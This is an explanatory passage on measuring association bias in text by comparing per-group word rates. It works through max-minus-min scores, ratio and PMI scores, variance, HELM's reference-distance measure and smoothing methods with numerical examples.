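# Measuring association bias by counting words per demographic group, and the limits of max-minus-min scores

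## What is counted, and how the score is computed

Association bias is a systematic difference in how strongly text links words or concepts to different demographic groups. A collection of news articles shows it if "nurse" appears near "she" much more often than near "he". A set of machine-written stories shows it if "violent" often describes characters of one religion but rarely those of others. Interest in association bias comes mostly from natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, because language models learn from huge text collections and can reproduce the biases in what they write. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) applies the term to models themselves, defining it as systematic differences in how a model encodes words that refer to demographic groups.

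Many measures of association bias compare the vectors a model uses to represent words. The simplest measure uses only word counts. It calculates what share of each group's text a given word makes up, then subtracts the lowest share from the highest to get the word's max-minus-min score. Researchers must decide which text belongs to which group, what counts as an occurrence, and what to divide by. Published studies make these choices differently, often while using the same symbols.

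### Association, representation and unequal performance

Representation bias concerns how often text mentions a group at all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark of language models, distinguishes it from association with an example of four model-written sentences. Three are about a mathematician and contain the words "his", "he", "his" and "her". The fourth describes a father, a son and a daughter playing soccer. To measure representation, the benchmark counts gendered words in all four sentences, finding five male and two female. For association with "mathematician", it counts only the sentences that mention the mathematician, which have three male words and one female. It then converts each pair of counts to shares, adds up their distances from an even split, and halves the total. The resulting scores are 0.214 for representation and 0.25 for association.

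Later work also measures representation and association separately. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of fairness measures, implements both counts, and *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) applies the representation count to text datasets. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure representation by comparing a dataset with an outside population. For instance, they note that Indigenous identities make up under 2% of one question-answering test and about 5% of US census estimates. For association they use a separate formula, based on how often group words and trait words occur together. Both measures are needed because a text can mention women and men equally often but use the word "nurse" only near words for women.

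Association bias concerns the people a text describes, while unequal performance concerns the people who use a system. Cabello and colleagues call equal performance across end users "empirical fairness". Their example is software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Testing it on sentences about women and sentences about men measures how it handles references to each group, but testing empirical fairness would require sentences written by women and by men. They add that people with dyslexia might get worse service from a language tool even if the training data included them in proportion, because their spelling varies more. Association bias might still predict unequal treatment, but the evidence from both Cabello and colleagues and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) is discouraging.

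### How text gets a group label

A group label is the mark that assigns a piece of text to a demographic group. Studies attach it in three ways.

The context-window method assigns a word to a demographic group when a term for that group appears nearby. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, count a word toward the female group when "she", "her", "woman" or a similar word appears within ten words of it on either side. They tried windows from five to fifteen words, and also a version with no fixed limit in which a neighbour's weight shrinks with distance. Narrow windows pick up words closely related to the person, while wide ones pick up the general topic. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, use spans of three sentences and count a span for a group only if it contains a word from that group's list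 and none from any other group's. Without a rule like this, "nurse" would count for both groups when it appears between "he" and "she".

The choice of label words matters as much as the width of the window. *The Pile* (2021), a paper describing a large collection of training text, could not use "black" and "white" as race labels because the words so often mean colours. It instead counts words near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", which leaves out every passage that identifies people some other way. A label word can also appear near a word for someone it does not refer to. In "the physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed", one of the sentence patterns that Zhang and colleagues discuss, "physician" and "secretary" both fall within the window of "she", though the pronoun refers to only one of them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* warns of a subtler problem,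 which linguists call marking. Writers may add a gender word when they find the person's gender unexpected. If they write "male nurse" for a man but just "nurse" for a woman, the male count for "nurse" goes up because they think of nurses as women.

Tagging each document with a group avoids having to guess which nearby words describe that group. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, linked clinical notes from a Boston hospital to admission records to tag each note with its patient's recorded race and gender. Every word of the note then counts for that patient's group, whether or not it describes the patient. "Refused" occurred 15.38 times per 10,000 words in notes on Black patients and 7.75 times in notes on white patients. A tag can also describe the author. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016),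 a study of African-American English, attaches census-based demographic proportions to the people who wrote the messages. Counts from such data measure how members of a group write, not how others write about them, even though the formulas look the same.

The third method is to name the group in a prompt and have a language model write the text. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, asked models for stories of at most ten sentences about a character in an everyday place. They changed the character's gender, race or religion and kept the rest of the prompt the same. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) uses a similar method with targeted messages for men and women and for four age bands. The researcher knows which group each text was meant for and can generate the same number of texts for every group, which isn't possible with a newspaper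 archive. However, when Pan and colleagues put two characters from different groups in one story, they could no longer give the whole story a single group label, so they used a second language model to identify which traits belonged to which character.

### From counts to P(w|g)

Once the text has labels, the basic quantity is the conditional word probability P(w|g), which is the share of the words in group g's text that are word w.

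P(w|g) = (occurrences of w in g's text) / (all words in g's text)

"Words" here means running words, or tokens, so a word that appears five times counts five times. Soetan reports P(w|g) multiplied by 10,000, so 15.38 per 10,000 is a P(w|g) of 0.001538. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) estimates P(w|g) in the same way from text generated for each group, but counts classes of similar short phrases instead of words.

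Bordia and Bowman also write P(w|g), but they compute a different quantity, so their figures are not directly comparable with Soetan's. They take w's share of the words near group g's label words, then divide it by the label words' share of the whole corpus. If female label words make up 1% of a corpus, the result is a hundred times the plain share. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

Some studies count documents instead of tokens and report the share of a group's documents that contain the word at least once. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two groups each have 100 documents of 1,000 words. In the first group, one document uses "nurse" 50 times, and in the second, 50 documents use it once each. The token share is 0.0005 in both groups, but the document shares are 1% and 50%. Counting documents stops one repetitive text from dominating, but it makes the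 result depend on document length, since a long document has more chances to contain any given word. Readers therefore need to know which unit a study counted.

A more consequential switch is to turn the probability round. P(g|w) is the share of word w's occurrences that fall in group g's text. It answers a different question: given that a reader has met the word "mathematician", how likely is the surrounding text to be about a man? The two are related by Bayes' rule:

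P(g|w) = P(w|g) × P(g) / P(w)

Here P(g) is group g's share of all the labelled text, and P(w) is word w's share of that text. Because of the factor P(g), a group with more text gets a larger P(g|w) for every word, even if each word appears at the same rate in every group's text.

The mathematician example is of this kind. Male words make up three of the four gendered words near "mathematician" (75%), but they also make up five of the seven gendered words overall (71%), so most of the tilt reflects how common male words are in the text. As a proportion of each group's own words, three of the five male words and one of the two female words occur alongside "mathematician". Bare counts need the same caution. *Argument from Old Man's View* (2020), a study of bias in collections of online debates, found that in one collection science terms appeared in a sentence with "his" 2,006 times and with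 all the female identity words combined 1,396 times. These two counts alone cannot show whether debaters link science to men or just write "his" a lot.

P(g|w) is useful for finding words typical of one community. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* does this by averaging the demographics of the people who used each word. P(g|w) also reflects the raw mix of people a reader encounters, which presumably affects the reader's impression of who mathematicians are. For comparing groups with unequal amounts of text, however, P(w|g) is more suitable because it adjusts for those amounts.

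### The max-minus-min score

For one word, the score is the highest P(w|g) among the groups minus the lowest:

score(w) = max P(w|g) − min P(w|g)

The score is 0 when every group has the same rate, and in principle it can reach 1. It does not show which groups have the highest and lowest rates, so a report has to name them separately.

With two groups, the score is the absolute difference between two rates, |P(w|g₁) − P(w|g₂)|, known elsewhere as the demographic parity gap. Demographic parity is a fairness standard for yes-or-no decisions, such as whom to invite to an interview, and it requires that every group receive a "yes" at the same rate. In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) applied the gap to associations between labels that software had attached to photographs. For example, they subtracted the probability of the label "bike"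 given "woman" from its probability given "man". They kept the sign of the difference, which shows which group the label is more associated with and which is lost when taking the absolute value.

A case with three groups shows the whole calculation. Groups A and B have 100,000 tokens each, and group C has 10,000.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the group's text | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | |
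| "family": occurrences | 400 | 300 | 30 | |
| "family": share of tokens | 0.0040 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |
| "nurse": occurrences | 20 | 5 | 0 | |
| "nurse": share of tokens | 0.00020 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.0002 |

"Family" scores 0.0010, five times the 0.0002 for "nurse", so it ranks higher. But "nurse" is more unevenly used across the groups. Its rate in group A's text is four times that in group B's, and it never appears in group C's, while the rate of "family" is only a third higher in A's text than in the other two. Scores that divide one rate by another, such as ratio scores and pointwise mutual information, would rank "nurse" first. The zero for group C may be due to chance, though, because even at A's rate, a text of 10,000 tokens would contain "nurse" only about twice.

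The "family" row also shows the effect of using P(g|w) instead. Groups B and C use the word at the same rate, but B accounts for 41% of its 730 occurrences and C for 4%, only because B has ten times as much text.

### Where the summary comes from

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) calls the number computed for each group a "base metric" and a single number that summarizes them, like the one in the last column of that table, a "meta-metric". It lists the highest value minus the lowest as one meta-metric and names the fairness toolkit Fairlearn as using it. Fairlearn defines its demographic parity difference as the largest group selection rate minus the smallest. PyTorch's *DemographicParityDifference* returns the maximum difference between any two groups, which is the same quantity. The max-minus-min score applies this summary to text, using a word's share of a group's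 tokens as the base metric instead of the share of people in the group who get a "yes".

Bommasani and Liang argue that bias is always relative to a reference, and that researchers should state which one they use, such as equal association with every group, the make-up of the labour force, or a model's training data. Anyone who uses a score that is zero when all rates match takes equal association as the reference, even if they haven't considered the choice.

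A small gap between groups also doesn't show how high or low their rates are. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed models photographs of faces and asked questions that a face cannot answer, such as whether the person is a nurse or a doctor. Their "association gap" is the largest difference between groups in how often a model gives an answer instead of declining. Of the eight models, Llama-3.2-Vision had the smallest gap, 0.7 percentage points, because it guessed about nearly everyone, giving an unsupported answer 99% of the time.

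That study applies the max-minus-min score to multiple-choice answers. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the labels that annotators give to text about different groups, and Cabello and colleagues apply it to accuracy. No published study appears to apply it to token-based P(w|g) across several groups, as defined above. Soetan compares word rates across several groups but subtracts the rate of a fixed reference group, white men, instead of the lowest rate. The choice matters for "agitated", which occurred 4.62 times per 10,000 words for Black patients, 4.38 for white, 4.17 for Hispanic and 0.00 for Asian patients. The Black rate is about 0.2 above the white rate, and the Hispanic rate is about 0.2 below it. The max-minus-min score would be 4.62 per 10,000, mostly because the Asian rate is zero.

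The closest match is the "distinctiveness score" of Pan and colleagues. For a concept and a group, they count how many of the group's characters the concept describes, subtract the lowest such count among the other groups, and divide by the first group's total. The top group's score equals the max-minus-min difference in document shares only if all groups have equal totals, which their design intends by using equal numbers of stories per group. Applied to "family" in the table, the formula would give group A (400 − 30) / 100,000, or 0.0037. This is almost four times the true difference in rates, mainly because group C has less text and therefore a low count. Pan and colleagues also count concepts, such as "laid-back", rather than individual words. A language model extracted these concepts from the stories, and a second program merged near-synonyms.

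Because the score subtracts the minimum, a high score shows that a concept is much more frequent for one group than for the group where it is least frequent. Pan and colleagues read it as a sign that the concept is much more frequent for that group than for any other. If a concept described 60, 58, 20 and 10 of every hundred characters in four groups, the top group would score 0.50 and the runner-up 0.48, and both would look distinctive. Something like this seems to have happened in their results. Two of the three highest-scoring race associations in their single-character stories are "nostalgic" in arts and leisure settings, one for white characters and one for Asian characters.

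## What the formula registers and what it misses

Even if a researcher knew every group's true rate for every word, the max-minus-min score would hide some differences between groups, because it uses only the highest and lowest rates and keeps only the difference between them. Five of its properties follow from a few lines of algebra. Each alternative score changes some of these properties but usually introduces a drawback.

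### Five properties

A word's score cannot exceed its highest group rate, because the lowest rate is never negative. Rare words therefore score low, however uneven their use across groups. If a slur occurs 0.02 times per thousand words in text about one group and never in text about any other, its score is 0.02 per thousand, the maximum for a word with that highest rate. If "the" occurs 60 times per thousand words in one group's text and 59.5 times in another's, its score is 0.5 per thousand, 25 times as high.

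Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, found this problem when they ranked the words Democrats and Republicans used about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000 by the difference in rates. "To" dominated the top Democratic words, which also included "my", "and" and "for". "The" dominated the Republican ones, which also included "of", "not" and "be". A common remedy is to delete such function words before ranking. Monroe and colleagues object that this also deletes "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, and moves other frequent words up the list, such as "Senate", which came out as a Democratic word. They attribute the prominence of frequent words to chance variation, which changes the difference most for those words. But even with unlimited text, the ceiling would keep rare words near the bottom.

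The score also ignores every group between the highest and the lowest. Take three words and five groups, with exaggerated rates per thousand words to keep the arithmetic simple:

- "violent": 10, 0, 0, 0, 0
- "quiet": 10, 5, 5, 5, 0
- "doctor": 10, 10, 10, 10, 0

All three words score 10, even though one group stands out for its association with "violent" and one for the omission of "doctor". The scores alone don't distinguish these cases.

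The score also doesn't show which group has the higher rate. With two groups, the sign of the difference would show this. Few researchers have used signed scores with more than two groups. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, tested 15 scores that can handle more than two groups and found that only two were signed. Those two quickly revealed that a sentiment classifier rated sentences mentioning cisgender people as less positive than sentences mentioning other gender groups. No formula can distinguish praise from insults using counts alone. "Brilliant" and "stupid" get the same score if their rates match, so someone has to judge the words.

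Merging two groups can never raise the score, and splitting a group can never lower it. Let groups a and b have n_a and n_b tokens. The proof takes two lines:

P(w|a or b) is the weighted average (n_a × P(w|a) + n_b × P(w|b)) / (n_a + n_b), so it lies between P(w|a) and P(w|b).

After a merger, the highest rate is therefore no higher than before and the lowest is no lower, so their difference cannot grow.

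In the earlier example with groups A, B and C, merging A and C lowers the score for "nurse" from 0.00020 to 0.00013, and splitting them again raises it back. A study that divides "Asian" into several nationalities will therefore report scores at least as high as a study of the same text that does not. The number of groups also affects comparisons between attributes. Czarnowska and colleagues used three age groups and thirteen disability groups, and a very high or very low rate is more likely among thirteen groups than among three. They argue that a bias score should not depend on the number of groups. The max-minus-min score does, and they found three published scores that also do because of faulty averaging.

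With two groups and token shares, adding up the scores of all words gives twice the total variation distance between the groups' word distributions:

Σ |P(w|g₁) − P(w|g₂)| = 2 × (total variation distance)

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the combined share of any set of words. It is 0 if the groups use every word at the same rate and 1 if they have no words in common. The factor of two arises because each group's shares add up to 1, so a group that uses some words more than the other group does must use other words less. In the earlier example, group A uses "family" and "nurse" a combined 1.15 more times per thousand words than group B does, so it must use all other words 1.15 fewer times. If those other words are counted as one word, the scores add up to 2.30 per thousand and the distance is 1.15 per thousand. With three groups, the sum of the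 scores equals the sum of the three pairwise distances. No such rule holds for four or more groups, or for document shares, which do not add up to 1.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

The ratio score divides one group's rate by another's:

ratio = P(w|g₁) / P(w|g₂)

For several groups, the usual ratio divides the highest rate by the lowest, and Lum and colleagues list it next to the max-minus-min difference. A ratio does not limit rare words to small scores, so "nurse" would score above "family" in the earlier example. With two groups, the ratio also shows direction, since it is above 1 for words that g₁ uses more. The highest-to-lowest ratio loses that direction and, like the difference, ignores the groups in between. It also cannot rise when groups merge, for the same reason as the difference. Summing the ratio over all words does not give a meaningful total, but summing the logarithm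 of the two-group ratio, weighted by P(w|g₁), gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another well-known measure of distance.

The ratio has no finite value when the lower rate is zero, so "violent", "quiet" and "doctor" would all get infinity. Rare words also tend to dominate the rankings. *Measuring Keyness* (Evert, 2022), a review of scores for finding words typical of one text collection compared with another, describes ratio scores as biased towards very infrequent words. Scores based on significance tests have the opposite bias and often pick out function words.

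Aka and colleagues worked out partial derivatives for each score, which explain why the difference and the ratio rank labels differently. In a text of 10,000 tokens, one more occurrence of a word raises its rate by 0.0001. This changes the difference by the same amount whether the word had occurred once or a thousand times, but it doubles the ratio if the word had occurred once and raises it by only 0.1% if the word had occurred a thousand times. Their rankings of photo labels followed this pattern, with common labels at the top by difference and rare ones at the top by ratio.

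The log-odds ratio compares odds, meaning the probability of a word divided by the probability of any other word:

log-odds ratio = ln[ P(w|g₁) / (1 − P(w|g₁)) ] − ln[ P(w|g₂) / (1 − P(w|g₂)) ]

Swapping the groups changes only the sign of the score, so equally strong associations in opposite directions get scores of equal size. For token shares, the odds are very close to the probabilities. For "nurse", the probability ratio between groups A and B is 4 and the odds ratio is 4.0006. For document shares, the two ratios can differ widely. If a word appears in 90% of one group's documents and 60% of another's, the probability ratio is 1.5 but the odds ratio is 6, which does not mean that the word is six times as common.

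In the Senate speeches on abortion, the odds that Republicans would use a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those for Democrats. Monroe and colleagues found that word informative, but not "April", which had a higher ratio of 7.4. Words used by only one party got infinite scores, including "bankruptcy" for the Democrats and "industry" for the Republicans. "Bankruptcy" was connected to abortion, because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop clinic protesters from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy, but hardly anyone would call it the defining word of the debate. Adding half an occurrence to each count made the scores finite but still left obscure words at the top. Monroe and colleagues propose other remedies, including an informative prior, which is a form of smoothing.

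### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often a word and a group occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, g) = ln[ P(w, g) / (P(w) × P(g)) ]

Here P(w, g) is the share of all labelled tokens that are word w in group g's text. Studies of association bias often report the PMI for one group minus the PMI for another. Aka and colleagues show that this simplifies. P(w) appears in both terms and cancels out, and P(w, g) / P(g) is just P(w|g). What remains is the logarithm of the ratio score:

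PMI(w, g₁) − PMI(w, g₂) = ln[ P(w|g₁) / P(w|g₂) ]

A PMI difference therefore has all the properties of a ratio score, including the infinite values, and agreement between the two does not independently confirm either. The PMI for a single group, by contrast, compares the group with the whole text, most of which comes from that same group if it is large. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the tokens and uses a word four times per thousand, while group B supplies 10% and uses it once per thousand. The PMI is 0.08 for A and −1.31 for B. The word looks almost neutral for A and strongly avoided by B, although the two rates establish only a difference of 1.39, the logarithm of 4.

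Normalised PMI divides each PMI by a term that depends on frequency. Aka and colleagues, who favour it, consider two versions:

PMI(w, g) / −ln P(w)

PMI(w, g) / −ln P(w, g)

Both published formulas omit the minus signs, which would reverse the direction of every result, so anyone who copies them should check the sign. Dividing by −ln P(w) partly restores the advantage of common words. For example, if two words are both four times as frequent in one group's text as in another's, but one makes up 1% of all tokens and the other 0.01%, the normalised difference is 0.30 for the common word and 0.15 for the rare one. The unnormalised PMI difference would be 1.39 for both.

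The version with P(w, g) is also convenient because its value approaches −1 instead of minus infinity as a word disappears from a group's text, so a program can assign −1 to a zero count. But this version can report a difference between groups whose rates are identical. Suppose two groups use a word four times per thousand tokens, and a third uses it once per thousand. If the three supply 45%, 5% and 50% of the text, the normalised PMI is 0.074 for the larger of the two matching groups and 0.055 for the smaller. The difference of 0.019 comes entirely from their sizes. The max-minus-min score for those two groups would be zero.

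### Using every group's rate

Variance takes the groups in between into account. With K groups, rates Y₁ to Y_K and mean rate Ȳ, the formula is:

variance = Σ (Y_k − Ȳ)² / (K − 1)

Lum and colleagues include variance in their list of summaries, although they had found nobody using it to summarise gaps between groups. They also list the generalised entropy index. Economists use this index to measure inequality, and the fairness toolkits AI Fairness 360 and LiFT apply it to groups or individuals. In its simplest form, it equals half the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, with the variance divided by K instead of K − 1. Another option, which Czarnowska and colleagues call pairwise comparison, averages the differences between all pairs of groups. The table applies these scores to the three example words. It also includes HELM's measure, the distance from an even split, which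 the next part explains.

| Score | "violent" (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) | "quiet" (10, 5, 5, 5, 0) | "doctor" (10, 10, 10, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-minus-min | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average pairwise difference | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Variance | 20 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Distance from an even split | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generalised entropy index | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.125 |

A score that uses all five rates can still fail to distinguish the words. The average pairwise difference is the same for all three. Variance separates "quiet" from the others but is the same for "violent" and "doctor", because one group far above four others produces as much spread as one group far below them. Only the entropy index gives three different values, because it divides by the mean. That division also lets rare words reach higher scores and makes the index undefined for a word that no group uses.

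Variance lowers the scores of rare words even more than max-minus-min does. If a word's rates are all a tenth of another's, its max-minus-min score is a tenth as high, but its variance is a hundredth as high. Variance also changes when groups with the same rate are merged. If one group uses "violent" at a rate of 10 and four groups never use it, merging those four raises the sample variance from 20 to 50, while the max-minus-min score stays at 10.

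Some scores combine variance with logarithms. The Categorical Bias Score in *FairLangProc* uses a language model to find the probability of each group's word in a sentence such as "[blank] is an engineer". It divides this by the word's probability when "engineer" is blank too, then takes the variance of the logarithms across groups. This treats rare and common words equally. Language models normally give every word a nonzero probability, so zeros are seldom a problem here, but the same formula applied to word counts would be undefined whenever a group never used the word.

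A list of each group's signed distance from the mean loses much less information than a single score. For "violent", it is +8 for one group and −2 for the other four, and for "doctor", it is +2 for four groups and −8 for the last. But the list has five numbers per word instead of one, which makes it harder to rank thousands of words. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting per-group results whenever possible, and treat a single score across all groups as a starting point for closer inspection.

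### Distance from a reference distribution

Another family of scores asks how a word's occurrences divide among the groups, and compares that division with a reference. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, usually called HELM, measures "stereotypical associations" in this way, as in the earlier mathematician example. For a term t and k groups, counting only the model outputs that contain t, the formulas are:

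share(i) = (words from group i's list) / (words from all the groups' lists)

score(t) = ½ × Σ |share(i) − 1/k|

The final score is the unweighted average over a list of terms. The highest possible score for k groups is (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for HELM's two genders and 0.67 for its three racial groups, so gender and race scores are not on the same scale. HELM identifies race by surnames such as "Huang", "Garcia" and "Nelson", and has no list for Black people. Its professions include "nun" and "businessman", which specify gender, and each counts as much in the average as "teacher". Its adjectives include both "compassionate" and "venomous", so the average does not show which groups are associated with favorable words.

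These shares estimate P(g|w), not P(w|g), so a model that mostly writes about men will get a high score for nearly every term. HELM allows other references, and using each group's share of all the group words solves this problem, because by Bayes' rule the score is then zero exactly when every group has the same P(w|g). In the mathematician example, this reference lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.036.

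*CLEVA* (2023), an evaluation platform for Chinese language models, adopted HELM's measure. But scores called "stereotypical association" are not always comparable. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024), a survey, reports a score of 0.8556 from a test based on gendered words. HELM's formula gives at most 0.5 for two genders and would need at least seven groups to reach 0.8556, so the survey presumably used a different distance or scale.

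Bommasani and Liang offer a more general recipe, which they call DivDist, short for "divergence between distributions". It has three steps:

1. Measure the strength of association between the concept and each group. For text, this is the number of three-sentence spans that mention the concept and that group alone.
2. Divide each strength by their total, to get shares.
3. Compute a distance between these shares and a reference that the researcher chooses.

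The default distance sums the absolute differences without halving them, so on identical counts it gives twice HELM's value. The choice of reference can change the score by more than this factor of two. If 75% of the spans about scientists are about men, the default score is 0.5 against an even split, 0.3 against a workforce that is 60% male, and zero against training data with the same 75% share.

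With two groups, an even split as the reference, and x and y as the larger and smaller strengths, the default reduces to a short formula:

DivDist = (x − y) / (x + y)

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by y gives (r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is x/y. This puts the ratio on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes infinite values finite, but any concept that occurs with only one of the groups still gets the maximum of 1, whether it occurs once or a thousand times. WordScores, a method that political scientists use to place texts on a left–right scale, applies the same formula to word rates. When Monroe and colleagues tried it on the Senate speeches, obscure words used by a single party again ranked highest. Multiplying each result by the word's total count, as WordScores in effect does later, produced values that correlated at over 0.998 with the plain difference in rates. If both groups had equal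 amounts of text, the two measures would be exactly proportional.

With more groups, and equal amounts of text per group, HELM's halved distance from an even split is the share of a word's occurrences that would have to move to other groups to make the split even. This is 80% for "violent". It is 20% for both "quiet" and "doctor", so the distance cannot distinguish a word that is more common for one group from a word that is absent for one group. Merging groups can also raise the score, because it changes what counts as an even split. If the four groups for which "doctor" appears are merged into one, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Adding together the merged groups' reference shares avoids this, but then the reference is no longer an even split.

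Bommasani and Liang checked how much their results depended on such choices. Scores stayed fairly stable when they changed the word lists, the way of computing shares or the distance. Five language researchers also judged 40 text spans by hand and agreed well about which gender each concept was associated with (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Bommasani and Liang's review of other measures describes an earlier score for several groups that added a concept's associations with the groups together instead of comparing them, so "scientist" would get a high score if it were strongly linked to men and women alike.

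### The case for the plain difference

The max-minus-min score always lies between 0 and 1. It is defined even when a group never uses the word, so it doesn't need the small made-up count that keeps a log-odds ratio from becoming infinite. Multiplied by a thousand, it is the number of extra occurrences per thousand words, which a reader can understand without training in statistics. Monroe and colleagues quote an analysis by Sacerdote and Zidar which found that Hillary Clinton used "security" 8.8 times per 10,000 words and Barack Obama about 6.8 times. The difference of about two uses per 10,000 words needs no explanation, unlike the equivalent log-odds ratio of 0.26.

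Ratios can mislead when the rates behind them are missing. A word that occurs 0.04 times per thousand words for one group and 0.01 for another is "four times as common", but a person reading about 33,000 words on each group would see it only one extra time for the first. Czarnowska and colleagues found this effect when they compared error rates for sentences with female and male names, where the rates were so low that a tiny gap produced a large ratio. They note that the reporting of health risks has the same problem, and that a ratio can also make a large gap look small when both rates are high. They argue that readers can understand absolute differences without the original rates as long as they know the range of the scale.

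Using only the extremes also has an advantage when there are many groups, because averaging dilutes the difference if only a few groups differ from the rest. If one group out of five uses a word 10 times per thousand and the others never do, the average distance from the mean is 3.2. With one group out of twenty, it falls to 0.95. The max-minus-min score is 10 in both cases.

Differences are also easier to combine across words than ratios. The signed difference for "nurse" and "nurses" together is the sum of their separate differences, while combining their ratios requires the underlying rates. The max-minus-min score for a set of words is at most the sum of their separate scores, but it can be much less. If "actor" occurs once per thousand words in text about men and never in text about women, and "actress" the reverse, each word scores 1 per thousand, but the two counted together as one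 occupation score zero.

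## Smoothing and cut-offs

In the earlier example, "nurse" never occurred in group C's 10,000 tokens, so the max-minus-min score uses a rate of zero for that group. Across the three groups, the word makes up 25 of 210,000 tokens, and at that rate a text of 10,000 tokens would contain it 1.2 times on average. If occurrences were independent, about 30% of such texts would not contain it, so the zero is weak evidence that writers avoid "nurse" for group C.

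Researchers handle rare words in two ways. Smoothing adds small artificial counts, or pseudo-counts, so that an unseen word gets a rate above zero. A cut-off drops words seen fewer than a set number of times, such as 100. Both can also change the results for words with plenty of data, and they tend to affect the smallest group most.

### Adding the same count to every word

Add-one smoothing adds one occurrence of every word to every group's text. Add-alpha smoothing allows any amount α:

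smoothed P(w|g) = (occurrences of w in g's text + α) / (all words in g's text + α × V)

V is the number of different words in the vocabulary, and the term α × V keeps each group's rates adding up to 1. An online textbook from Stanford NLP explains that smoothing is needed because raw shares are usually too high for words that appeared, and zero is too low for words that could have appeared but did not. In Bayesian terms, smoothing starts with the assumption that all words are equally common and updates it with the data.

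Add-one smoothing falsely assumes that all words are equally common, and this distorts the rates of small groups more than those of large ones. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, it adds 20,000 pseudo-counts to each group, which is a fifth of group A's real word count but twice group C's. The rates for "family" in groups A, B and C change from 0.0040, 0.0030 and 0.0030 to 0.00334, 0.00251 and 0.00103. Groups B and C used the word at the same rate, but B's smoothed rate is more than twice C's, and the max-minus-min score rises from 0.0010 to 0.0023.

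Rewriting the formula as a weighted average shows why. For a group with n tokens:

smoothed rate = k × raw rate + (1 − k) × 1/V, where k = n / (n + α × V)

The weight k on the real data is 5/6 for groups A and B but only 1/3 for C. If two groups have the same raw rate p, their smoothed rates differ by the difference between their weights times (p − 1/V). Since 1/V is one occurrence per 20,000 tokens, C, the smallest group, appears to underuse any word more common than that.

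Add-one smoothing also hides the words that distinguish the small group, C. Suppose "temple" occurs 30 times in C's text and never in A's or B's. Its raw score is 0.0030, three times that of "family". After smoothing, it scores 0.0010, less than half as much as "family".

A smaller α distorts max-minus-min scores less. With α = 0.01, the method adds only 200 pseudo-counts per group, and "family" scores 0.00105. But a small α makes ratio scores depend mostly on the pseudo-count. The ratio of A's rate for "nurse" to C's is 5.3 with α = 1, 7.5 with α = 0.5 and 204 with α = 0.01. The max-minus-min score for "nurse" stays between 0.00014 and 0.00020.

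Published studies use different smoothing values. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) measures gender association with a difference in pointwise mutual information and adds 0.5 to each count. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2022), a companion paper by Valentini, Rosati and colleagues from the same group, adds 0.01. If male and female terms are equally common in a text, a word that occurs five times near male terms and never near female ones would score about −2.4 with the first value and −6.2 with the second.

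In *Classy words*, a notebook of worked code for these scores, Kessler calls it a common error to add α to the word's own count but leave the other words' pseudo-counts out of the total. This leaves the score for "family" at 0.0010, because the totals barely change. But with α = 1, "nurse" gets a higher rate in group C, where it never occurred (0.0001), than in group B, where it occurred five times (0.00006). Group C's rates would also add up to 3 instead of 1.

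### Pseudo-counts that follow word frequency

An informative prior gives common words larger pseudo-counts than rare ones. The researcher chooses a background text and a total mass M of pseudo-counts, and divides M among the words in proportion to their frequency in that text:

pseudo-count of w = M × (w's share of the background text)

With M = 1,000 and the three groups pooled as the background, "family" gets 3.48 pseudo-counts in each group and "nurse" gets 0.12. The table compares the results with those from the earlier methods.

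| Smoothing | "family": A | "family": B | "family": C | "family": score | "nurse": score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00400 | 0.00300 | 0.00300 | 0.00100 | 0.00020 |
| Add-one | 0.00334 | 0.00251 | 0.00103 | 0.00231 | 0.00014 |
| Add-alpha, α = 0.01 | 0.00399 | 0.00299 | 0.00294 | 0.00105 | 0.00020 |
| Informative prior, M = 1,000 | 0.00399 | 0.00300 | 0.00304 | 0.00099 | 0.00019 |
| Informative prior, M = 10,000 | 0.00395 | 0.00304 | 0.00324 | 0.00091 | 0.00014 |

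The smallest group's rate still moves furthest, but it moves towards the pooled rate of 0.0035, a sensible guess for a group with little data. Under add-one smoothing it moved towards 0.00005. The choice of mass can still change which group has the lowest rate. With M = 10,000, group C's smoothed rate for "nurse" is slightly above B's, so B replaces C as the lowest.

Kessler prefers to scale the pseudo-counts to each group's size, and recommends ten times as many pseudo-counts as real tokens. This suits the log-odds method described below but does not improve the max-minus-min score. Every group's rate moves ten elevenths of the way towards the background rate, so every word's score falls to one eleventh of its raw value. The words' ranking stays the same, and group C gets no extra correction for having little text.

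### Adding to the rate instead of the count

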